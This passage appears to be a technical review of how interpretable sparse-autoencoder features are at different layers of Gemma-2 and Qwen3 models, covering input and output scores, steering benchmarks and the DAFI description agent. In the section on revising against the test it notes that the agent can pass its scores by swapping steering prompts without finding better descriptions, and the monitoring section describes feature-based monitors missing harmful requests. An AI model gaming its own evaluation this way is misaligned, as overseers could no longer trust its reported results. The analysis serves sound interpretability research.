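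Some features may have no fixed list of promoted tokens. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the logits changed, using three kinds of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, just before the halfway point. Few features changed the logits in a consistent direction. Features that help the model copy a word or follow a rule from the prompt mostly had scattered effects. After "In my experience,", such a feature has nothing to copy, so it could get a low output score even if it matters a great deal in other prompts. Low scores in the middle layers therefore don't show that features there have no describable effect.

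Steering strength also matters. For the output features whose settings the team lists, the best factors were between 1.6 and 6, below the factor of 10 used for the output score. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that steering at one typical strength shows only part of what a feature does. They studied features labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activate them most. Steering these features switched Qwen3-1.7B to a contemplative voice and Gemma-2-2B to a collective "we". Neither change would be easy to guess from the label or capture with a list of 20 tokens.

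Arad and colleagues anticipate the objection that the logit lens is hard to interpret in early layers. They reply that many early features have coherent token lists, as the high input scores in layers 0 and 1 show. One layer 1 feature has "cleared", "clearing" and "clearance" at the top of its list and activates on "cleared" and "clearing". A layer 0 feature has a list of tokens that begin with "in", and it activates on the last syllable of "elastin" and "fibrillin".

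These examples show that early lists are meaningful for many features. But an early list can be coherent because it repeats the activating tokens, which is what a high input score measures. The examples therefore support the input score in early layers, but not the use of the same list to decide whether an early feature affects the output.

### Features with both scores high

Most features score low on at least one of the two measures, but a few hybrids score high on both. One is the "contact" feature in layer 18. Its list starts with forms of "contact", the word that activates it, and includes "lenses" further down. When the team amplified the feature after "The news mentioned", the model kept writing "lenses". Similarly, amplifying the "have" feature in layer 3 led to "been", and amplifying a layer 20 feature whose list starts with forms of "mission" led to "statement".

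In each case, the generated token often follows the token at the top of the list. To test this more generally, Arad and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two tokens occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

They calculated it for each feature's top logit-lens token and the tokens it produced under steering, using counts from a collection of web text. Whatever their output score, features with an input score of at least 0.1 had much higher values than pure output features, whose average was negative. The team attributes the negative average to successful steering, which often generates the top token itself, because a token rarely occurs twice in a row. The counts covered only 100 to 200 pairs of tokens per model.

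The team concludes that hybrids may be less useful for steering, since someone who amplifies "contact" probably doesn't want text about lenses. The classification also depends heavily on the list of 20. The "primary" feature leads to "school" just as the "contact" feature leads to "lenses". If "school" were on its list, the "primary" feature could have a high output score and count as a hybrid, even though the model would behave the same under steering.

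### Choosing features for steering

The output score can be used to predict which features are worth steering with. Arad and colleagues tested this by having the models continue 50 short openings, such as "Findings show that", for up to 20 tokens. They counted how many tokens from $L_f$ appeared in each continuation and called the average "generation success". For each feature, they tried 12 steering factors from 0.2 to 20. They excluded factors with generation success above 3, where the text tends to become repetitive, and chose the remaining factor with the highest ratio of generation success to perplexity. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, here Gemma-2-9B, and is lower for fluent text.

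Without a filter, generation success averaged 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4. Random subsets of the same sizes did not improve it significantly.

Part of the gain comes from depth alone, because features with high output scores are mostly in late layers. When only layers 16 to 25 of the smaller model and 24 to 41 of the larger one were used, the average was about 0.8 before any filtering. Filtering again raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, so the output score also helps choose among late features.

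However, this test favours the output score, because the test and the score count the same 20 tokens. A feature that reliably made the model write about schools would have a generation success near zero if its list contained only forms of "primary". The test shows only that a feature's effect on its listed tokens after one prompt predicts its effect on those tokens in longer texts.

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) for comparing steering methods, is a more independent test. A language model answers instructions while being steered towards a concept, and a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than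 simple alternatives.

Arad and colleagues ran the benchmark on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, using features from layers 20 and 31. The table compares their results with those of Wu and colleagues. ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples, LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and prompting asks the model to include the concept.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
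| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement for SAEs, which is true relative to the scores that Wu and colleagues published. Relative to Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run, the scores are 1.9 times as high in layer 20 and 1.2 times as high in layer 31. The team suggests that the rest of the improvement, which was there before any filtering, came from different instructions or the judge's instability.

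The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because the filtered averages leave out concepts whose features failed the threshold, while the averages for ReFT-r1 and LoRA include every concept. If the feature for a particular concept is filtered out, that indicates steering with it will probably fail, but the filter can't supply a better feature.

### A smaller model without the gain

Liu and colleagues applied the output-score filter to 500 pairs of concepts and features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. It did not improve the AxBench scores, which averaged 0.140 without a filter. They tested each filter at every possible share of retained pairs and compared the areas under the resulting curves. Their own filter, which uses a language model to judge whether steering will work based on DAFI's descriptions and scores, did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score.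 If both percentages refer to these areas, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

The two teams' procedures differ in many ways, most of which Liu and colleagues list themselves:

| | Arad and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | Gemma-2-2B |
| Layers | 20 and 31 of 42 | 20 of 26 |
| Judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
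| Instructions | From text, maths or code datasets, to match the concept | From AlpacaEval, a general set of instructions |
| Choice of steering factor | Best ratio of generation success to perplexity | Best rating from the judge |
| Largest factor | 100 | 10 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The choice of factor matters. When Liu and colleagues used the ratio rule on their own generated texts, the average fell from 0.140 to 0.105. They expected some of this drop because the judge's rating is also the final measure. But the average score on the smaller model also declined at factors above 2, and at factors of 3 and above the text was mostly repeated tokens. On this model, a high output score was a less reliable sign that the steered text would stay fluent and follow the instruction. The team calls its result consistent with the gain on the larger model, but did not repeat the experiment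 on that model.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, provide evidence that model size alone is not the reason. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, and tested them with AxBench's steering score. Selecting features by output score raised the average steering score in all three models, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.23–0.29.

Another possible reason is layer depth. Wang and colleagues used a middle layer of each model (layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B), where the filter raised scores by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.8. Arad and colleagues found a factor of 1.9 at 48% depth and 1.2 at 74%, and Liu and colleagues found no gain at 77%. Low output scores are common in middle layers, so a filter has many poor features to remove there, while more features in late layers would pass anyway. This pattern comes from only six combinations of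 model and layer across three different procedures, and nobody seems to have tested it by running one procedure across all layers.

### Choosing features without the list

Wang and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't use logit-lens tokens. It records how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its top $k$ predictions:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{steered}} - C_k^{\text{normal}}.$$

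Features with a large change in either direction steered an average of 52.5% better than those with high output scores. This comparison somewhat favors the new measure, because the researchers sorted features into tiers and kept the tier that steered best for each SAE. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) similarly starts by dropping features if steering with them barely changes the next-token probabilities. The "primary" feature would probably pass this kind of filter, since its effect on "school" would count.

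If features divided into detectors and drivers, what activates a feature should be a poor predictor of how well it steers. Arad and colleagues conclude that input activations have "little predictive power for finding good steering features". Wang and colleagues compared whole SAEs and found a weak relationship. The rank correlation between an SAE's average detection score and its steering score was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better. The correlation fell to about zero when they kept only the features that steer best. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, report that rankings based on activations miss some useful features. Replacing half of the top 100 features with random ones from slightly further down the ranking sometimes improved steering.

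Jørgensen and Hansen used activations more carefully and got a different result. They searched posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, for features that are active throughout posts with a particular user-assigned tag, such as "baseball", and rarely elsewhere. They also required an output score of at least 0.001. For several of the sites, steering with the selected features in layers 17 and 32 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B came close to LoRA's published AxBench score.

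Removing the output-score requirement reduced performance only modestly. Features selected without it still steered better than random ones when both sets kept their original Neuronpedia labels. Many of these features therefore detect a subject and also make the model write about it, in layers at both 40% and 76% depth. The input score could miss this overlap because it counts only exact token matches, and a feature for baseball might peak on "inning" but promote "pitcher".

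## Does the difference between layers remain when descriptions are improved?

In Gemma-2-2B, most of the difference between layers disappears when descriptions are improved. Liu and colleagues ran DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), their agent for describing a feature's inputs and effects, on features from five layers and let it revise its descriptions. First drafts of the effect descriptions scored twice as high in layer 24 as in layer 0, but after revision the two layers scored about the same. By this measure, early features do have effects that can be described, but good descriptions of them are harder to find. The main reason for caution is that the agent revised its descriptions using the same scores by which they were judged, and could change the steering prompts as well as the wording.

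### How the agent works

For each feature, the agent writes one description of its inputs, another of its effects, and an explanation of how the two are connected. For the feature that activates on cats and promotes "cute", the explanation might be that mentions of cats move the model towards affectionate language.

The agent usually starts by drafting the input description from Neuronpedia texts that activate the feature. A language model then writes new texts to test this description. Next, the agent amplifies the feature in up to five texts that already activate it and records which tokens' logits rise and fall the most. It drafts the description of effects from these tokens, and the account connecting inputs to effects from the evidence about both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro does the writing and most of the judging.

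When a description fails its test, the agent chooses a repair that suits the failure. If texts that fit the input description don't activate the feature, the agent narrows the description. If the feature activates on texts that the description should exclude, the agent states the exclusions and tests again. If the description of effects misses promoted tokens or covers suppressed ones, the agent can reword it, look at more tokens, replace the steering prompts, or change the steering strength and the token at which it steers. The agent works for up to 10 rounds, repeats only the steps that a repair affects, and keeps the best complete set of three texts. Successful repairs become "skills", written notes that guide its work on later features.

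A feature in layer 18 failed every test at first because its draft description mixed the idea of adding with words about supplements. After five rounds, the agent had narrowed the description to words in several languages for adding something, such as "append" and "bolt on", and had excluded words such as "extra". The feature then passed every test, with a near-perfect score for its effects.

### What the scores measure

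DAFI's Input score combines two rates. Activation coverage is the share of texts written to fit the description that activate the feature, and boundary rejection is the share of near misses that don't. With $P$ for the fitting texts, $B$ for the near misses, $f(x)$ for the feature's activation on text $x$, and $\tau$ for a threshold calculated for each description,

$$\mathrm{Act} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\mathbf{1}[f(x)>\tau], \qquad \mathrm{Bnd} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathbf{1}[f(x)\le\tau],$$

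$$S_{\text{in}}^{\text{DAFI}} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Act}\,\mathrm{Bnd}}{\mathrm{Act}+\mathrm{Bnd}}.$$

To pass, a description needs at least 0.8 on both rates. The near misses make this a stricter test than detection with random passages.

DAFI's Output score measures how well a description matches the tokens whose logits change under steering. Let $T^+$ and $T^-$ be the 30 tokens that rise most and the 30 that fall most, and let $\Delta_t$ be the change for token $t$. A language model decides whether each token fits the description ($a_t = 1$) or not ($a_t = 0$). The score is

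$$S_{\text{out}}^{\text{DAFI}} = \frac{\sum_{t\in T^+} a_t\,\Delta_t \;-\; \sum_{t\in T^-} a_t\,|\Delta_t|}{\sum_{t\in T^+}\Delta_t}.$$

A description passes at 0.5. Suppose that steering the cat feature gave only these six changes:

| Token | Change in logit | Fits "affectionate words" | Fits "words that describe animals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cute | +2.0 | yes | yes |
| lovely | +1.5 | yes | yes |
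| furry | +0.5 | no | yes |
| xml | +1.0 | no | no |
| fierce | −1.5 | no | yes |
| wild | −0.5 | no | yes |

The rises add up to 5.0. "Affectionate words" covers 3.5 of this and none of the falls, so it scores 3.5/5 = 0.70. "Words that describe animals" covers more of the rises (4.0) but also 2.0 of the falls, so it scores (4.0 − 2.0)/5 = 0.40 and fails.

Two properties of this formula affect the comparison of layers. A feature that promotes tokens with nothing in common can't score well unless its description is so vague that it also covers suppressed tokens. The score is also a ratio, so multiplying every change by the same number doesn't alter it, and a feature with a weak but coherent effect can score as high as one with a strong effect.

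The Functional score is a judge's grade, from 1 to 5, for the explanation that connects a feature's inputs to its effects. An explanation needs at least a 4 to pass, which requires a clear connection with evidence from both the inputs and the effects.

### Before and after revision

The team took 50 features from each of five layers. The table gives the average for the first draft and then for the final version.

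| Layer | Activation coverage | Boundary rejection | DAFI's Output score | Functional score | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.920 → 0.960 | 0.936 → 0.960 | 0.230 → 0.682 | 2.92 → 3.94 | 10% → 84% |
| 6 | 0.844 → 0.952 | 0.788 → 0.920 | 0.313 → 0.714 | 2.72 → 3.86 | 6% → 74% |
| 12 | 0.840 → 0.948 | 0.804 → 0.900 | 0.276 → 0.664 | 2.94 → 3.92 | 6% → 74% |
| 18 | 0.864 → 0.904 | 0.748 → 0.908 | 0.338 → 0.719 | 2.62 → 3.94 | 4% → 78% |
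| 24 | 0.864 → 0.940 | 0.736 → 0.940 | 0.468 → 0.697 | 3.68 → 4.28 | 14% → 90% |

In the first drafts, descriptions of effects do better in late layers and descriptions of inputs do better in early ones. Revision shrinks the gap in DAFI's Output score between layers 0 and 24 from 0.238 to 0.015. It adds 0.452 in layer 0 and 0.229 in layer 24, whereas it should have helped early features less than late ones if early features had no describable effects. Much of the gap between layers on this measure therefore comes from how hard it is to find a good description.

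The same is true of inputs. Boundary rejection falls from 0.936 in layer 0 to 0.736 in layer 24 for the first drafts, but only from 0.960 to 0.940 after revision. The low first-draft scores in late layers mean that features were active on texts just outside what the description covered, so the drafts were too narrow or too vague about where the concept ends. In the "don't stop" error, by contrast, the description covers too much. That error would lower activation coverage, which differs much less between layers.

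Late features can also need more context to activate. In a separate test on 100 features, the agent looked for activating tokens by placing every token in the vocabulary after a start-of-text marker. It asked for further searches for only five features, all in layer 18. One of them didn't activate on any token alone, but it activated on 39 tokens when they followed "Despite", as in "Despite flawless". A description that lists only those tokens would leave out the need for "Despite".

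The account connecting inputs and effects is still best in layer 24, where 90% of features pass every test, compared with 74% in layers 6 and 12. With 50 features per layer, these rates have margins of roughly 8 to 12 points, so the 16-point lead is only just larger than chance would explain. Inputs and effects may be easier to connect near the end of the model, where fewer layers lie between the feature and the output.

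The researchers don't report how much DAFI's Output score varies between features. If its standard deviation were 0.25, each layer's average would have a margin of error of about ±0.07. The first-draft gap between layers 0 and 24 is clearly too large for that margin to explain, but it could explain the remaining differences.

### TokenChange on the same measure

TokenChange, which averages the effect of a feature over random prompts, also scores much higher in late layers. The team compared it with DAFI on 100 of the features, 20 per layer:

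| Layer | TokenChange | DAFI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.108 | 0.637 |
| 6 | 0.270 | 0.651 |
| 12 | 0.194 | 0.617 |
| 18 | 0.355 | 0.696 |
| 24 | 0.461 | 0.733 |

TokenChange includes the later layers that VocabProj leaves out, and its scores still rise with depth here. Leaving those layers out therefore can't be the only reason early features are hard to describe.

DAFI's first drafts also score half as much in layer 0 as in layer 24, even though they use texts that activate the feature. So random prompts don't seem to explain the whole difference between layers, although an early feature's effect may appear only in texts that activate it. The tokens an early feature promotes may also be more mixed, so that an explainer seldom finds their common theme on its first attempt. The agent can then find a better theme in the same tokens, or change the prompts until the tokens have a clearer one. The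 study doesn't measure how much each of these two changes contributes to the gains.

The comparison also disadvantages TokenChange. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not distinguish promoted from suppressed concepts in their descriptions, but DAFI's Output score subtracts points for covering suppressed tokens. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they graded TokenChange's descriptions on effects in random prompts or in activating texts. If they used activating texts, a description could be right about the average effect and still fail. DAFI also used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, compared with about 4,800 for TokenChange, so part of its lead comes from using more tokens.

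On these 100 features, DAFI's own scores still rise by 0.096 from layer 0 to layer 24, compared with 0.015 for all 250. If both tables come from the same runs, the average for the other 30 features per layer falls from about 0.71 in layer 0 to about 0.67 in layer 24. This suggests that the choice of features can produce gaps of 0.1 between layers.

An experiment that used no written descriptions also suggests that early features affect the output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. They set each feature's activation to zero and measured the change in the model's logit for that word. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, the logit fell significantly in 178 of 208 layers. Zeroing early features disrupted later layers, while zeroing late features changed the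 output directly.

Many of these effects were small. For content nouns, the largest group, only 13% of deletions changed the logit by more than 0.1. Some of the drop is unsurprising because the team chose features whose decoder directions lie close to the word's embedding. In models that reuse the embedding matrix for unembedding, such a feature adds directly to the word's logit. The result still fits the idea that early features have real but often weak effects. DAFI's Output score would not distinguish these weak effects from strong ones.

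### Revising against the test

DAFI's agent stops working on a feature once it passes every test. This rule alone brings the layers' scores closer together, because the agent keeps improving only the weak descriptions. A late feature that starts at 0.6 may stay there, even if a better description would reach 0.9. The similar final scores show that early features can reach the same standard, but the best possible descriptions may still be better in some layers than in others.

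Many descriptions ended well above the pass mark. Raising the mark for DAFI's Output score from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the share of features that pass every test from 80.0% to 62.8%, so most of the features that had passed still did. The team reports that the agent needed an average of 2.92 rounds per feature, but not how this varied by layer, which would have measured more directly how hard each layer is to describe.

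The agent can also raise its scores by changing the conditions of the test. For example, an early feature might promote words about royalty in two texts and unrelated words in three others. The agent could replace those three texts and bring "royalty" up to a passing score without finding a better description. The final description would then cover the feature's effects in only some contexts. Input descriptions have the same problem, because stating an exclusion also changes which near misses the language model writes.

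An earlier version of DAFI's Output score steered all features in the same way. The later version calibrates the strength for each feature, partly to correct for drift between layers. Both columns of the results use the same scoring, so calibration can't explain why the gap between layers closes after revision, but the gap in the first drafts could have been larger without it.

To check whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro favoured its own descriptions, the team had GPT-5.6-Sol grade the final ones from the same evidence, without seeing the original grades. The two models agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for DAFI's Output score and 80.4% for the Functional score. At least 86% of the features had passed the Output threshold, and two judges who each passed 86% at random would agree 76% of the time, so the correlation of 0.78 between the models' Output scores is better evidence of agreement than the 87.1%.

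The two judges' Output scores differed by 0.129 on average. If this reflects random error of equal size in both, keeping the best of three attempts would raise the average by about 0.1 without any real improvement. The average rose from 0.325 to 0.695, so luck in the grading can explain only part of the gain. But the second judge saw the prompts and token changes that the agent had selected, so it couldn't correct for the agent choosing favourable evidence. The team gives no second-judge scores by layer.

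Two of the researchers rated 40 features without knowing the automatic scores or each other's ratings. Their ratings of the connecting accounts correlated with the Functional score at 0.81 and 0.78, and their pass decisions matched it for 95% and 92.5% of features. They also rated how well the descriptions fit the inputs and the effects, but the study reports agreement only for the connecting accounts. The Output scores, which change most clearly with depth, therefore have no published human check.

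The agent's gains might also not carry over to other tests. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier agent that proposes several descriptions of a feature's inputs and revises them after targeted experiments. It reached 78.3% on DAFI's Input score, compared with 91.4% for DAFI. But an agent presented in *automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, only matched the descriptions from EleutherAI's one-pass library, Delphi, on detection and fuzzing. Human experts did worse than both. Detection and fuzzing can miss errors that near misses would reveal, so they may not register some improvements, and they concern only inputs.

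The agent's descriptions also helped to predict which features steer well on AxBench, which gives some support from outside DAFI's own scores, though only for layer 20. On 50 features that the agent had not learned from, 58% passed every test without skills, and 92% passed with the skills it had learned from 120 others. The agent therefore did more than memorise its earlier features, but its skills could include ways of passing the tests as well as ways of finding better descriptions.

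### Do middle layers have describable effects?

The revised descriptions of layer 12 features reach 0.664 on DAFI's Output score, almost as high as in the other layers. Arad and colleagues, whose output score counts only logit-lens tokens, found values near zero at this depth and suggested that middle features may play intermediate roles. DAFI lists the tokens that actually change, and by that method a short description can capture the effect of most layer 12 features. For example, one feature responds to currencies and promotes words for countries and nationalities, such as "Somalia" and "Mexican".

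This counts against treating a low lens-based score as evidence that a feature has no describable effect. The evidence is less direct for roughly layers 13 to 17, where both of Arad and colleagues' scores are low, because DAFI's sample includes layers 12 and 18 but none between them. It would be surprising if effects were describable in those two layers but not in the ones between, though nobody seems to have tested this.

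Layer 12 has the lowest revised Output score of the five layers, and both TokenChange and DAFI's first drafts do worse there than in layer 6. All these differences are small and the samples overlap. Liu and colleagues write that what layer 12 features do can be described coherently even though their effects on tokens remain indirect.

Hoang and colleagues found that few features at this depth change the logits in a consistent direction. Features involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that stayed within a few directions than copying and rule features did.

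A description in words can stay true even when the direction of a feature's effect on the logits changes between texts. If the currency feature promotes "Somalia" in one text and "Mexican" in another, the two changes in the logits may have little in common, but "countries and nationalities" describes both. Many layer 12 features may therefore promote words with a consistent theme even though the direction of their effect varies. Describing features by theme would not help with copying features, because the words they promote have no common theme. DAFI's five steering prompts are too few to show whether a theme holds in most of the texts where a feature is active.

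Low lens-based scores are still informative about steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which covers steering vectors in general, reports that the plain logit lens strongly predicts how well steering works, despite its mismatch with earlier layers. The paper's framework predicts that SAE features are most useful where a concept is present but not yet aligned with the output. A feature in the middle of a model can thus have a describable effect and still be a poor choice for making the model write a particular word.

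### An uneven profile in Qwen3-1.7B

The scores are much less even in Qwen3-1.7B, the only other model that Liu and colleagues tested. They ran DAFI on 20 features from each of five layers, with and without the skills it had learned on Gemma. The table gives the final scores, with coverage and boundary rejection for the runs that used the skills.

| Layer | Activation coverage | Boundary rejection | DAFI's Output score, no skills | DAFI's Output score, with skills |
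|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.446 | 0.475 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.176 | 0.327 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.518 | 0.535 |
| 21 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.371 | 0.506 |
| 27 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.573 | 0.605 |

With skills, the best and worst layers differ by 0.278 on DAFI's Output score, compared with 0.055 in Gemma. Layer 7 has the lowest Output score, and its input descriptions are also poor, since 43% of the texts written to fit them failed to activate the feature. The middle layer scores higher than the layers on either side of it, so there is no sign of a gap in the middle. With only 20 features per layer, the smaller differences mean little, but the difference between layers 7 and 27 is probably too large to be due to chance.

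The agent revised less on Qwen, averaging 1.45 rounds with skills, about half as many as on Gemma, and its average Output score stayed just below the pass mark. The study doesn't show whether more revision would have evened out the layers or whether the agent stopped because it couldn't find better descriptions.

The SAEs for Qwen also differ from Gemma Scope, keeping the 50 largest activations at each token instead of using a threshold for each feature. Cho and colleagues found that the causal effects of single-word features differed more between families of SAEs than between model sizes within a family, which they attribute to differences in training. The flat profile across layers in Gemma could therefore depend on Gemma Scope. One uneven result from a different model and type of SAE is not enough to show whether it does.

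### How inputs and effects are related

Of the 215 Gemma features whose descriptions passed on both sides, 63.7% were classed as a "shift" (different but linked meanings), 29.3% as "equivalent" (the same core concept), and 7.0% as a "break" (no supported link).

The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. In the check on 40 features, the two researchers chose the same label only 70% of the time. One feature in layer 0 responds to "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". The team counts this as a shift because isolation can evoke negative feelings, but another reader might see no clear link. The link is clearer for a feature in layer 18 that responds to "get it right" and promotes "first" and "attempt", as in "get it right first time".

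The method probably finds more links than a neutral comparison would. DAFI searches for a connection between inputs and effects, can change the steering context when the connection is unclear, and favors versions in which all three tests pass. It also steers in texts about the feature's own subject, where related words are more likely to appear. This may be one reason why breaks are rarer here than in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' comparison of MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions, where 13% of pairs were unrelated.

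Liu and colleagues don't break the relations down by layer, so their results can't show whether inputs and effects become more or less similar in deeper layers. The higher Functional score in layer 24 doesn't show this either, because a well-supported shift can score as high as an exact match in meaning.

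## How should the interpretability of different layers be compared?

Comparing layers requires at least two scores, one for inputs and one for effects, because the order of the layers can depend entirely on the score used. In the first drafts by DAFI, the agent that Liu and colleagues ran on Gemma-2-2B, the two scores rank the layers in exactly opposite orders. DAFI's Input score is highest at layer 0 (0.93), followed by layers 12, 6, 18 and 24 (0.79). Its Output score is highest at layer 24 (0.47), followed by layers 18, 6, 12 and 0 (0.23).

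Both orders come from the same 250 features and the same explainer. The exact reversal is partly luck, because layers 6, 12 and 18 are within about 0.02 of each other on inputs, but the gap between layers 0 and 24 is large on both scores. The Functional score, which measures the link between inputs and effects, gives a third order: 24, 12, 0, 6, 18.

A weighted average of the two scores would give a single ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. Layer 0 ranks above layer 24 only if DAFI's Input score gets more than about 64% of the weight. One score combines two pass rates and the other is a ratio of logit changes, so a gain of 0.1 means different things on each, and no choice of weights is neutral.

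Revision removes most of the conflict in Gemma, and in Qwen3-1.7B the last layer had the highest revised scores on both sides. But explainers usually write a description in a single pass, so DAFI's first drafts are closer to what people normally compare. Liu and colleagues conclude that depth changes which part of an explanation is easiest to recover, but that this does not make every late feature a better target for intervention.

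Layer 0 may score highest on input-based measures partly because its features are simple. Liu and colleagues noticed that they often capture parts of words, capitalisation or punctuation. Parkhamchuk and Payne, whose LessWrong post compared an agent with EleutherAI's Delphi, found that such features tend to score well whichever method describes them. They scored three descriptions of each of 27 features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, averaging the results of detection, fuzzing and a third test. The best description scored 91.6% on average for features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activation, and 76.7% for features where every token accounted for less than a tenth. Each group had only five features.

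### What benchmarks and feature browsers use

SAEBench's automated interpretability score covers only inputs. Wang and colleagues define it as the accuracy of a detection test on held-out sequences. The test involves no steering, so a layer could get a high score even if its features had no effect on the output. The chance level also depends on how many of the sequences activate the feature. If 4 of 14 do, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 71%.

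The score is at least repeatable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test with five random seeds on one Gemma Scope SAE from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. By Chanin's calculation, two single runs have to differ by about 0.016 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A gap of 0.05 between two layers would be well above that threshold.

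That threshold covers only the noise from scoring a fixed SAE. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design on the same layer, three times each. The interpretability score varied more between training runs and between checkpoints than between variants. So if each layer has only one SAE, a gap between layers could come from the training runs. Chanin checked several other SAEBench measures against synthetic data with known features, but could not check the interpretability score this way because it needs real text.

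A single input score per layer measures only how often a language model, given short descriptions of the layer's features, can recognise the passages that activate them. A low score could be due to the features, the explainer or the test.

The test can even give a better description a lower score. Parkhamchuk and Payne studied one feature that seems to predict words related to applications. A human description of this role scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the activating text scored 85.5%. Among the layer's first 50 features, they counted seven that seemed to be mainly about the output but whose Delphi descriptions missed this. Their own agent could steer the model but rarely did, because the steering results did not raise its scores. If such features are more common in late layers, an input score will favour incomplete descriptions there.

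The feature browser Neuronpedia has at least two types of description. In one, the explainer receives only activating examples, and in the other it also receives the feature's top logits. Liu and colleagues list nine features with their Neuronpedia descriptions. All five from layers 0, 6 and 12 have descriptions based on activations alone, while all four from layers 18 and 24 have descriptions that also use logits. Nine hand-picked features can't show how Neuronpedia assigns the types, but anyone who uses its descriptions to compare layers should check which type each feature has. Otherwise, late layers might look more interpretable, especially when judged on effects, because their explainer received more evidence.

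### Monitoring

A program can detect a subject in a text from a feature's activation alone, whatever the feature's effect on the output. A monitor for legal citations could therefore use a feature from any layer, as long as the feature activates on citations and little else. For this purpose, an input score is a more sensible way to compare layers than an output score.

This argument fails when a feature doesn't activate on some texts that fit its description. Detection tests are bad at revealing this, because their positive examples are passages where the feature is active. If a feature activated on only half of all harmful requests and on nothing else, the description "harmful requests" would still score well.

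Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, but no description of the feature, and had it write 10 similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. DAFI's activation coverage also drops when a feature is insensitive, but a low score could instead come from a bad description.

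They sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, again in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They kept the 2,061 that had enough examples and still activated on shortened texts. Of these, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Within that group, 82 features (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. The true share of insensitive features could be higher, because the filter tends to keep common and simple features.

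In a blind check of features with high interpretability scores, people rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so the quality of the generated texts does not explain the failures. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a narrower one activates instead. For example, a feature for mathematics may stay inactive on a text about algebra because a feature for algebra activates.

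The Gemma results cover only layer 12, so they don't show whether sensitivity changes with depth. In an experiment by Bolik and colleagues, adjectives switched off fewer of a noun's features in early layers than in later ones, which hints that sensitivity may fall with depth. A monitor that relies on one late feature for "shovel" may therefore be more likely to miss a "yellow shovel" than one that relies on an early feature.

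### Steering

For steering, the effect is what counts. Someone who wants the model to write about war needs a feature that promotes words about war, whatever activates it. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, provide some evidence that descriptions of effects are better for this. Their framework scores a description on four measures:

- Clarity: whether texts written from the description activate the feature more strongly than random texts.
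- Responsiveness: whether natural texts about the concept activate the feature more strongly than other texts.
- Purity: whether strong activations occur only on the concept.
- Faithfulness: whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept more often.

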